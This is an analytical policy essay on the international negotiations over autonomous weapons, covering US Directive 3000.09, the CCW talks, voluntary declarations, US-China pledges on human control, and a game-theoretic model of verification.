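Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. They review both the weapon and how and where the armed forces intend to use it. The directive also requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and later monitoring for changes in the surroundings, the data or the use that could cause failures. It aims to prevent "unintended engagements", which include attacks on people the commander did not mean to target and civilian harm beyond what the law allows.

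The directive regulates procedure but not the choice of weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, said that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023). Breaking Defense later reported that the department can waive most of the senior review when the military need is urgent. Human Rights Watch (2023) saw the directive as a sign that the department was serious about having a policy, but judged it an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and security risks.

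### Where Russia, India and Türkiye differ from Washington

All four governments hold that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and none has asked for new prohibitions. They differ on what clarifying existing law should achieve.

The United States wants the group to specify how each rule applies, and the Draft Articles would have somewhat limited a state's choice of methods. Russia would leave that choice entirely to each state, so a government could agree that control is necessary without ever having to explain what it did to ensure control.

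Türkiye holds that references to control set no new legal standard, and it accepted the September text only as a "technical reference", according to a United Nations transcript. That text limited changes to mission parameters, though the limit was later removed. Türkiye's delegate understood it to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person had authorised beforehand. Part of her concern was industrial, and she asked that nothing in the report restrict legitimate research and development. Türkiye opposes any step towards a binding instrument, whereas the United States in 2024 had described the group's mandate as pointing towards an instrument of some kind.

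India's position is harder to classify. India objects to stigmatising the technology, which fits the claim that autonomous weapons may have humanitarian benefits, and its dislike of parallel rules fits the preference for existing law. But it also suggested that governments compare how they apply the agreed elements at home, which would open their methods to more outside scrutiny than Russia's position requires.

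### Whether general rules settle what is appropriate

The argument holds only if commanders and governments can work out from general rules what level of judgement is appropriate. The Pentagon's experience with its own directive gives some reason to doubt this. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who dealt with requirements in the Pentagon's joint office for countering small drones, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says that he was wrong and cites his remark as an example of confusion among military leaders.

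The department later described its policy in similar terms. According to a Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published in June 2026, the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require a person to approve the strike, though most readers would take the phrase to mean that. It may mean only that a person activates the weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

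The United States replies that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because weapons and battlefields differ. Humanitarian law has always relied on words like "feasible", and armies have learned to apply them. Close allies can also use different wording without disagreeing about the law. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the American phrase with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and describes them as separate policies with the same legal basis.

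Flexibility about the right level of judgement is still compatible with a common minimum, which American legislators have tried to write. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the directive's key phrase has lacked a clear definition, and describes the committee's attempt to supply one. Every system would have to allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or stop it, with fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. It would also have to give its controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

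The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and its Republican majority accepted language that came largely from two senior Democrats. If one legislature can set the same minimum requirements for a ship's gun and an attack drone, the variety of weapons is a poor reason to have no common standard. The United States could answer that the Draft Articles also contained common requirements. The disagreement would then be only about whether such requirements should bind states internationally.

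### Whether anyone can check self-chosen methods

Even vague rules might work if governments could see how others applied them. The United States publishes its directive, which is more than many states do, but it publishes much less about the results. In 2022, ten years after the directive introduced the full review, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered it, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The department may have had no weapons that needed the review, or those weapons may have been exempt. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the reviews nine months after the revised directive took effect, the department would not say which weapons had been through them.

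In its 2023 answers to Breaking Defense, the State Department contrasted American openness with the "opaque policies" of Russia and China. The department was defending the American approach, but the contrast also weakens the case for letting every state choose its own methods. If Russia's policies are opaque, the United States cannot tell what control Russia keeps over an autonomous weapon.

In 2024, the United States responded by suggesting more voluntary openness, through transparency and confidence-building measures within the expert group. It pointed to its non-binding Political Declaration of 2023, which asks participating states to publish information about their activities. Opponents of a treaty can also argue that a binding rule would not by itself give anyone access to another army's software. Voluntary openness has limits too. Türkiye's delegate, for example, said that nothing in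 the September report should require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology.

Checks within a single government are also uncertain. The Senate committee wanted the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. In the same year, according to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

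### States outside Additional Protocol I

Existing law differs between states. India, Türkiye and the United States are not parties to Additional Protocol I, so its more detailed duties, such as the Article 36 weapons review, may not bind them.

Türkiye's delegate relied on this difference when she read "must" in the September report as covering only duties each state already had, and she applied that reading specifically to legal reviews. A state that recognises no treaty or customary duty to review its weapons could therefore endorse the paragraph on reviews without having to conduct any.

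The United States can reply that it reviews its new weapons even though it has not joined the protocol. It also wrote the Draft Articles with six governments that have all joined, which suggests that states can agree on detailed requirements even when their treaty obligations differ. But this reply relies on national policy to do what the protocol would otherwise require. For a state that has joined neither the protocol nor a new instrument, whether existing law is adequate depends largely on what its government decides to do.

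### The revision of Directive 3000.09

A government can rewrite or withdraw its own policy without asking anyone else. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, a deadline that fell while the expert group was still negotiating in Geneva. The memorandum also requires a yearly review of the directive.

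The Xinhua journalist 谭 (2026), relaying the *Washington Post* in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, reported that the government had not published a new version of its 2023 directive by late September. Apparently none had appeared by early December either, so it isn't yet possible to say what the revision changes. The newspaper also found that several of the directive's provisions resemble the safeguards cut from the UN text in September. The administration was rewriting the directive at home, which gave it an obvious reason not to accept similar language abroad, but whether it acted for that reason is a guess.

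The memorandum contains some hints about the new version. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. That could mean fewer or faster reviews. It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. It does not use the phrase "human judgment", though the revised directive could still keep it.

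Defenders of national policy can point out that the directive has been fairly stable. It survived two changes of administration after 2012, and the 2023 revision kept most of its content. Regular revision can also be an advantage when the technology changes every year, and treaties are hard to amend. But other policies have been less durable. The June memorandum rescinded, in a single sentence, National Security Memorandum 25, the previous administration's 2024 policy on AI in national security, and the guidance issued under it.

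The Senate committee's draft would write the directive's review process into statute. If it became law, the Pentagon could no longer drop the reviews on its own. Congress could still repeal the requirement, and no other government would have a legal claim if it did.

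## The argument for agreeing on practice before law

A government can want a treaty on autonomous weapons and still think it is too early to write one. Singapore's delegate expressed roughly this view on 8 September 2026. He said that many countries would consider a legally binding instrument the "gold standard" and that Singapore shared their hope for robust rules. But he said a premature treaty would fall short of that standard, and one without the states most capable of developing and operating these weapons would "hardly be considered effective". According to the United Nations transcript, he suggested a new mandate for more detailed legal, operational and technical work as one option.

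The argument depends on two predictions. The first is that the leading military powers would stay out of a treaty written now, which is easy to believe given their conduct in Geneva. The second is that more years of non-binding work would make them more likely to join later. If the second prediction is wrong, waiting gains nothing, and states go without a smaller treaty that could have been in force during those years.

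Japan, South Korea and Britain made related points at the same meeting. Japan's delegate wanted "universal and effective norms" and rules that could win consensus. South Korea's delegate feared that separate efforts elsewhere would undermine the work, and the British delegate wanted any next step to preserve the previous week's consensus. Only Singapore's delegate explained what would make a treaty worth having. Britain later supported negotiations in November, so a government can hold this view and still be willing to start negotiating.

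The Philippines' delegate objected to leaving the subject mainly to the great military powers. Singapore's condition would in effect let those powers decide when a treaty is no longer premature. Even without them, a treaty would bind the armed forces of every state that joined, including states that buy their weapons from non-members.

### Why states choose informal agreements

Charles Lipson, in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), gave four reasons for preferring an informal agreement to a treaty. A government may want to avoid a formal and visible pledge, avoid ratification, keep the freedom to renegotiate as circumstances change, or reach agreement quickly. Lipson also argued that informal promises are less reliable, partly because they put less of a state's reputation publicly at stake than a treaty does.

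Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who helped devise the scheme of obligation, precision and delegation, developed the argument in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They use "soft law" for arrangements that are weak on one or more of those dimensions. Soft law is easier to negotiate, because governments bargain harder over words that will bind them. It also leaves governments more authority over their own decisions, which they guard most closely in matters of national security.

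Uncertainty gives states another reason to choose soft law. A government that cannot foresee how a technology will develop cannot tell whether a rule will help or hurt its interests. Soft law lets it accept precise rules without legal force, or binding but vague ones, and tighten them once it has seen how they work.

But Abbott and Snidal did not think soft law was always the better choice. Hard law is more valuable when a state could gain by breaking its promise and others would struggle to notice, because harsher consequences for violation make the promise more credible. Autonomous weapons fit the case for soft law because the technology is changing fast, but they also fit the case for hard law because an army might gain a great deal by ignoring a limit that its rivals observed. Abbott and Snidal also argued that soft law can be valuable without leading to hard law. Their theory explains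 why governments would choose a voluntary text, but Singapore's argument also depends on that text leading to binding law.

American officials have proposed such a first stage since at least 2016. Meier (2016), in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, asked the parties to start work on a non-binding document about best practice in weapons reviews, as an "interim step" while they worked out which weapons they were discussing. In 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’*, the State Department told treaty supporters they should back an American and allied proposal on existing law even if they saw it only as an "intermediate step".

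### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague on 16 February 2023. It covers much more than a treaty on autonomous weapons would. For instance, American officials worried about intelligence software that mistakes a hospital for a military base and misleads the person who orders the strike, and a weapons treaty might not cover that software.

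The fullest commentary is by Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the declaration. It has ten measures, under which states should, among other things:

- take steps such as legal reviews to ensure that their use of military AI is lawful
- have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of systems whose failure would have serious consequences
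- train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits
- give each system a well-defined use and test it throughout its life
- be able to respond to unintended behaviour, for example by deactivating the system.

Much of the declaration came from existing Pentagon policy, so the United States could endorse it without changing much. Other governments had more to learn from it. The endorsing states also promised to carry out the measures, release "appropriate information" about how they did so, and keep talking to each other. The declaration sets no deadline or format for the information and creates no body to collect it. Under one measure, methods and data should be open to audit, but only by a state's own defence personnel.

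On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. The number soon rose to 47, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. Neither China nor Russia was among the 47. The United States promised regular meetings for the endorsing states to share practices, and hosted the first in March 2024.

An informal text is easy to revise, but revision can also weaken it. According to Breaking Defense, the version launched in February 2023 called for human control over nuclear weapons. The ten measures in the November version do not mention nuclear weapons.

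### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a second voluntary process, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where governments meet with companies, researchers and campaigners. Each of the three summits so far has produced a non-binding document. The table draws mainly on *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. The 2026 figure comes from a later list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

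| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The count for 2023 is uncertain. A Reuters report at the time, published in the South China Morning Post as *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, put it at more than 60. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 85 states attended in 2026 but only 35 endorsed the document at the close. Ten more had joined by the time of the Spanish list.

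These figures count against the participation argument. China left the process after the first document and the United States after the second, even though the process imposed no legal obligations. This suggests that legal obligation is not the main thing keeping the leading powers away.

Several things could explain the drop, and none of them depends on whether the text was binding. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments reluctant to sign anything jointly (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). The United States had also turned against UN resolutions on military AI in 2025. The 2026 document was meant to put the earlier principles into practice, and its more specific requests may have deterred some governments even without legal force.

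Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Britain endorsed the 2026 document. So did Austria, Ireland and Panama, which want a protocol quickly, and Türkiye, which opposes any step towards one. A voluntary text can therefore bring together governments that disagree about a treaty, but the governments Singapore most wanted to include were missing.

An independent commission set up through the REAIM process had recommended a permanent forum for dialogue and a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons. The 2026 document includes neither. The missing forum matters more for the staged approach, because states cannot easily learn from each other without meeting regularly. The summit closed with no sign of another summit to follow.

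### Human control over nuclear weapons

The United States and China made a more limited pledge directly to each other. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (White House, 2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

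The sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons. AI could still analyse warnings of an attack or recommend a response, and both could shape what a president decides. The two governments did not define control or agree on how to show that they kept it.

A year later the UN General Assembly adopted a broader text, Resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It called for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI, and urged the nuclear powers to publish policies committing to this. The United States voted against and China abstained.

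RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* sets out their reasons. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI in these systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States and China may not have objected to the principle they had affirmed in Lima, but neither would support a wider version that included a request to publish their policies.

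The principle came up again when Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This wording extends the principle beyond nuclear weapons, but "major" leaves out an unknown number of smaller attacks, and a human can be involved without controlling anything. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent spoke on 20 November, hours before the talks in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a protocol.

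The exchange survived a change of president in Washington, which is modest evidence that an informal understanding can last. A more practical result came in September 2026, when the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If officials use the channel, each side could learn how the other's systems fail, which it could not learn from a statement of principle.

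### Whether practice can lead to law

Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense in 2023 that a state could endorse the Political Declaration, claim to follow it and violate it "with impunity". Treaties are often hard to enforce too. The more serious objection to the staged approach is that agreeing to one stage does not commit a state to the next. A government can praise a voluntary text as a first step, then refuse the second without breaking a promise. The United States backed REAIM documents in 2023 and 2024 and refused the one in 2026, with no obligation to explain why.

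Defenders of the approach can reply that shared practice may shape law even if states make no further commitment. One route is customary law, which forms when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. But the Political Declaration creates no new legal obligations, so following it is poor evidence that a state holds that belief.

A less direct route looks more promising. Humanitarian law already requires "feasible" precautions in attack. If most armies come to monitor their autonomous weapons and keep a way to deactivate them, an army that does neither will find it harder to argue that these precautions were not feasible. Practice could thus make a vague duty more specific without a new treaty, at least where the weapons and circumstances are comparable. Some earlier arms-control pledges also became treaties.

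The nuclear powers' votes also suggest that non-binding texts can matter. RSIS interprets their opposition to Resolution 80/23 as an attempt to guard against new expectations about their conduct. A government that thought such texts would have no effect would have had little reason to vote against one. But concern about new expectations can also make governments resist the voluntary stage, in which case agreeing on practice first loses its advantage over a treaty.

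In September 2026, Norway's delegate proposed negotiating binding rules and practical guidelines together, with separate expert meetings where necessary, as the CCW had provided for in its negotiations on explosive remnants of war. States could then keep learning while they negotiated. Singapore could still object that capable states might refuse to take part, but it could no longer argue that technical work had to come first.

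### What would show that states are learning

REAIM (2026) encourages each government to name an official to coordinate military AI policy, and to share its methods for legal reviews and risk assessments. It also suggests joint exercises, incident reporting and arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Outsiders could count these activities to see whether governments were doing what they had endorsed. It would be better evidence of learning if a government changed its testing or review procedures because of something another government had shared.

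Delegations in Geneva have already learned something from their talks. In 2016, according to Meier, some equated autonomous weapons with machines that could teach themselves, while others included simple computer-aided weapons already in service. The United States wanted to exclude air-defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis. Ten years later the expert group agreed on a characterisation of these weapons based on what a system can do. Agreement on words can hide differences, as the dispute over networks of sensors suggests, but the delegations are much closer to discussing the same thing.

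Weapons reviews are a less encouraging example. The United States made them the subject of its "interim step" in 2016, and in September 2026 its delegate still listed the review of modified systems among the questions that needed more time.

Delegates gave different reasons for the group dropping so much of its draft that month. Norway's delegate said that some measures, including human authorisation for significant changes to a weapon's mission, had not reached "sufficient maturity". Austria's delegate blamed late changes by a few delegations. More technical discussion would help with the problem Norway described, but probably not with the one Austria described, unless the objecting governments said what they still needed to know.

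The November 2026 talks did not produce a mandate to negotiate a protocol, but they gave the expert group until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, which need not be a treaty. A good test is whether governments can agree on when a software update should trigger a new legal review, because the answer depends largely on technical knowledge and they could settle it without deciding whether they want a treaty. If they still have no answer by 2028, twelve years after the United States proposed starting with reviews, it will be hard to attribute that to a lack of time.

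## The argument that principles are used to put off law

Many supporters of a treaty doubt that the talks need more time. They think some governments endorse principles and agree to further discussion because both demand less of them than law would and help to delay it. Human Rights Watch has made this accusation most directly. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) make a milder version of the argument. In September 2026, their delegates said that states had deliberated enough and should now negotiate, but did not question anyone's motives.

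The full argument is that a pledge relieves public pressure while requiring little of the state, that open-ended talks occupy the forum where states would otherwise make a treaty, and that governments can later cite a weak text as the agreed standard.

### Relief from public pressure

In February 2023, the United States issued its Political Declaration and the Netherlands issued a call to action at the first REAIM summit. The same month, nearly every country in Latin America and the Caribbean endorsed the Belén Communiqué, which called for the urgent negotiation of a binding instrument. Mary Wareham compared the three texts a few weeks later in Human Rights Watch's *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting*. She said that voluntary measures may appeal to countries that oppose new law but want to look as though they are "doing something". She also feared that the American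 and Dutch texts would encourage investment in autonomous weapons, since both accept developing them as long as this follows existing law and ethical principles.

The Political Declaration required little of the United States, but it is harder to show that it relieved pressure for a binding treaty. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. In an October 2026 poll that Løvold cites, 94 per cent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons. The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, and people can support a treaty without pressing their government for one. Still, demand for a treaty has persisted through several years of voluntary principles.

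The claim also fits American conduct less well after 2024. The United States voted against the General Assembly's resolutions in 2025 and 2026 and refused to endorse the third REAIM document. A government that valued pledges as a way to put off binding law would presumably have kept making them.

### Talks that occupy the forum

In September 2026 Russia's delegate called the CCW the best possible platform for the subject and said that discussing it elsewhere would be counterproductive, but he also wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. Together, these positions leave states nowhere to negotiate a treaty. Russia's resistance is not limited to AI. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate said existing law was also sufficient for explosive weapons in populated areas, and that the committee should take up new subjects only if the proposals already had consensus.

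The United States was willing to keep talking for longer than most states. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the US proposed a five-year mandate for talks towards a non-binding agreement. The first meetings were in 2014, so this would have meant about 17 years of discussion without a treaty.

A standing process can also require very little of governments. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament meetings, reports that the CCW's parties cut their 2025 annual meeting from three days to one, skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes. They had arranged the shorter format beforehand, so this is weak evidence of obstruction, but they used the time to schedule more sessions of the expert group.

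By September 2026 several delegations had lost patience. Austria's delegate said that another deliberative mandate would not solve the issues left open, and Brazil's said that merely continuing the current mandate was "not an acceptable outcome". Mexico's delegate did not want a new cycle of deliberations on the same questions. Panama's delegate proposed cutting the group's meetings to five days at most if it was only going to repeat itself. The ICRC's representative told the meeting that the group's mandate was finished.

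But the talks can delay a treaty only while its supporters choose to stay in them. Supporters have stayed largely because they want the major military powers to join. Staying has also given them a draft to work from, which would be unlikely if the talks served only to delay. ICRC (2026) judged that summer's draft elements a strong enough basis for negotiating a binding instrument in 2027, and its representative said much the same of the shortened report in September.

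### A weak text as the agreed standard

Human Rights Watch raised this concern when there were still only ten guiding principles. In its *Statement on Guiding Principles, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Bonnie Docherty objected that discussing the principles instead of the proposals for how to proceed could prejudice the debate. She said that some principles only restated the law and that none mentioned a binding instrument as a possible goal, although most states in the room had called for one. She also warned that loose wording could confuse settled law. The principles used "responsibility" sometimes for legal responsibility and sometimes for what delegates usually called human control.

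The principles became a reference point. In September 2026 India's ambassador said that the group's new elements "build upon and concretize" them, and suggested that states discuss how they were applying both. A text without legal force can gain authority in this way, as governments repeat it and measure later proposals against it.

A shared text becomes a problem if it falls short of the law. Brazil's delegate said that the September report did so because it failed to recognise the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited. A government could later cite the omission as a sign that states had not agreed on the rule. Panama's delegate seemed to foresee this, and put on record that the elements were not binding and that nobody could interpret them in a way incompatible with existing obligations. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*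 (2026) gives a related warning that the talks' growing focus on compliance with existing law may play down the wider importance of human control.

Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack gave the general theory in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010). They argued that soft law can also work against hard law, whereas other scholars had mostly treated it as an alternative or a complement. When states disagree about who should benefit and who should bear the burden, some may promote a nonbinding text to weaken or counter a binding rule they dislike. This is most likely when the powerful states are divided.

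One of their examples was the Codex Alimentarius, a set of voluntary international food standards. In 1995 a World Trade Organization agreement made these standards a benchmark in trade disputes. Governments then fought much harder over the wording of the standards, especially on genetically modified food, because a voluntary standard could now help decide a legal case.

The theory fits autonomous weapons in one respect, since a ban would burden the states that build them far more than the states that do not. But Shaffer and Pollack mostly studied nonbinding texts that competed with binding rules already in force. No treaty on autonomous weapons exists yet, so a nonbinding text can compete only with a proposed treaty.

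### Why opponents cut a non-binding report

The September 2026 report is the best test of the argument because it could not bind anyone, so a government that objected only to legal force had little reason to remove substance from it. Yet the United States and Russia reportedly worked hard to remove provisions on ethics, predictability and reliability. According to 谭, each country's team of lawyers was almost twice the size of other delegations. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that Washington formally approached at least six countries about the draft.

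One possible explanation is that these governments reject the substance of the principles and may not want to promise, even informally, that their weapons will be predictable or that commanders will consider ethics. If so, they should also refuse such provisions in their own national policies, and an assurance that a text will never become law should not change their minds.

The other explanation is hardening, in which a pledge's content becomes part of a treaty or customary law. Governments that expect this would treat a draft report as the first draft of a treaty. They might delete provisions they already follow at home, object most to words that point towards a treaty, and resist more as a decision on negotiations approaches.

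The evidence mostly suggests that the United States' position hardened. Several of the deleted safeguards resemble provisions in the Pentagon's own directive, and a senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the previous six months, as the review conference drew nearer. Opponents also had good reason to expect attempts to turn the text into law. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the expert group that March, the Stop Killer Robots coalition said that the text should become a binding instrument, and therefore asked the group to delete a phrase that set one list of measures apart from states' legal obligations.

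Türkiye's conduct supports the same conclusion, since it accepted nearly all of the report once it had ruled out a treaty as the next step.

Russia's motives are less clear. In November it reportedly objected to the word "negotiate", as the hardening explanation predicts, but also to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which describes content. Russia may both dislike the content and fear that it will become law.

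The lawyers may also have thought that some provisions described the law badly. For example, none of the basic rules on attacks uses the word "explainable", and a cautious government might not want a consensus report to imply that the law requires explainability. Such a government would be objecting to the substance of the provisions, but not necessarily to safe weapons.

The revised Pentagon directive should help distinguish between these explanations. If it keeps strong requirements on testing, reliability and human judgement, the United States was probably worried about international law rather than the safeguards. If it drops them, the first explanation becomes much more plausible.

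The campaigners' argument is hard to reconcile with the hardening explanation, because if opponents fear that principles will become law, principles are a risky way to delay it. Both can be right only if a vague text delays a treaty and a precise one brings it closer. In that case, an opponent's best course is to agree to a text and keep it vague. The September report is close to what such an opponent would want, but an honest compromise between governments that disagree could look much the same.

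### Doubts in good faith

Anyone who accuses the opponents of delay also has to explain what they accepted. The United States and Russia joined the consensus on control and human judgement. The characterisation of autonomous weapons stayed broad, as the ICRC had asked in August. EJIL:Talk! gives the example of a weather station supplying data to a missile battery that can fire without it. Earlier drafts would have excluded the station, but the adopted wording makes the boundary less clear. Governments that only wanted to strip the report of substance would probably have narrowed its scope first.

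The United States' approaches to other governments may also have a kinder explanation. One of the diplomats who described them said they showed the United States trying to reach consensus. Germany's delegate, who had wanted more in the report, called the report an "excellent result" given the differences between governments and the many ways the process could have failed.

A government can also doubt a treaty for reasons unrelated to delay, as the American and Singaporean arguments show. Britain's change of position since 2021 suggests that some governments that resisted at first were not committed to resisting forever.

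Supporters of a treaty can answer that motives matter less than results. The ICRC's representative told the September meeting that states could resolve the outstanding issues during negotiations and should not use them as a reason for delay. This is the most defensible form of the argument because it would hold even if every government were sincere. Its supporters still need a reason to think that negotiations would succeed where discussions under the same consensus rule did not. A deadline and an agreed legal form might help, but states could still veto an agreement.

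### Leaving the CCW

Human Rights Watch therefore concluded in 2023 that states should leave the CCW. Wareham wanted a forum that could decide by vote and include countries outside the convention. She said like-minded states had negotiated strong treaties this way in 15 months or less, presumably referring to those on landmines and cluster munitions. After the November 2026 conference, Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) urged frustrated states to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard".

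Stop Killer Robots cares more about starting negotiations than about which forum hosts them. Its August paper explained how the Article 8 route that Panama mentioned would work. A state sends a written proposal for a protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all the parties for their views. If at least 65 agree, he convenes a negotiating conference open to every state. The finished protocol would probably still face a veto.

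Three governments warned against moving the talks. South Korea wanted to keep all the major states involved, and India opposed parallel mandates and rules. South Africa's delegate said that spreading the discussions across several forums risked deepening divisions when states needed more coherence.

India's objection is the easiest for campaigners to discount, because India also asked for more time to deliberate and would keep its veto by staying in the CCW. South Africa's is harder for them to discount, because it wants a negotiating mandate and would naturally join any group that left. Having two processes also creates a practical risk. A strong treaty among some states and a weak CCW instrument could define the same weapons differently, and each government could cite whichever definition suited it. Shaffer and Pollack would expect states to exploit that.

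It is also unclear how many governments would leave. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that have expressed support for a binding instrument at some point. Its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a lower figure for the middle of the November conference. Neither figure shows how many would negotiate without the United States, Russia and China.

South Africa, India and South Korea gave their warnings in September, when the CCW's parties could still have agreed to negotiate a treaty. According to Løvold, Belgium's delegate said in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the convention. The parties then failed to adopt one, and South Africa now has to weigh its dislike of a second forum against two more years without the mandate it asked for.

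## The argument that rivals avoid limits they cannot verify

Leaving the CCW would free supporters of a treaty from the veto, but armies still would not know what software their rivals had put in their drones. On a strategic view of the talks, this matters more than whether governments are sincere or whose reading of the law is right. A government can want human control everywhere and still refuse to bind itself because it cannot verify that its rivals are complying. According to Dawn, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters in February 2026 that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". He said they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves compared with their adversaries.

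### Restraint as a repeated game

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players would both gain by cooperating, but each gains more by cheating a partner who cooperates. If they play once, both cheat. Rivals who face each other year after year can cooperate, because each can punish cheating later.

Suppose two states decide in every period whether to build weapons that break an agreed limit. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both build. A state that builds secretly while the other holds back gets 5, and its victim gets 0. The exact numbers are arbitrary. After each period of cheating, the victim finds out with probability p. If it does, both states build in every later period. A payoff one period away is worth d times the same payoff today, so a d close to 1 describes a patient government.

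Cheating for one period brings an extra 5 − 3 = 2 immediately. If the rival finds out, the cheater loses 3 − 1 = 2 in every later period, which is worth 2d/(1 − d) today, where d is the discount factor. A state holds back only if the probability of detection, p, times that loss is at least 2, which simplifies to p ≥ (1 − d)/d. The condition is the same for a state that intends to keep cheating until its rival notices. A patient government with d = 0.9 holds back if the chance of detection is at least about 0.11. At d = 0.7, the chance has to be at least about 0.43.

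If secret building yields 9 instead of 5, both the immediate gain and the threshold triple, and the threshold becomes 3(1 − d)/d. This is about 0.33 at d = 0.9, but above 1 at d = 0.7, where even certain detection would not be enough.

If a detected cheater also incurs a one-off penalty L for breaking the law, and the gain is back at 5, the threshold becomes 2(1 − d)/(d(2 + L(1 − d))). The table gives the minimum chance of detection in each case.

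| Payoff from secret building | Legal penalty L | d = 0.9 | d = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.33 | Impossible |
| 5 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Autonomous weapons might well belong in the rows with the higher payoff. A weapon that chooses its own targets can react in a fraction of a second, while a remotely controlled one has to wait for the radio link and the operator. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that an army facing an equally capable enemy could lose its weapons during that delay, before they fire. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the United States vowed in its 2025 National Security Strategy to dominate autonomous weapons, so Washington apparently also expects a large gain from them.

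### When legal form makes a difference

These formulas have no term for whether the limit is in a treaty or a declaration. Legal form helps only if it makes the consequences of a breach worse for the cheater or makes detection more likely. A treaty could worsen the consequences by giving injured states a legal claim or putting more of the cheater's reputation at stake, and it could improve detection by requiring inspections or reports.

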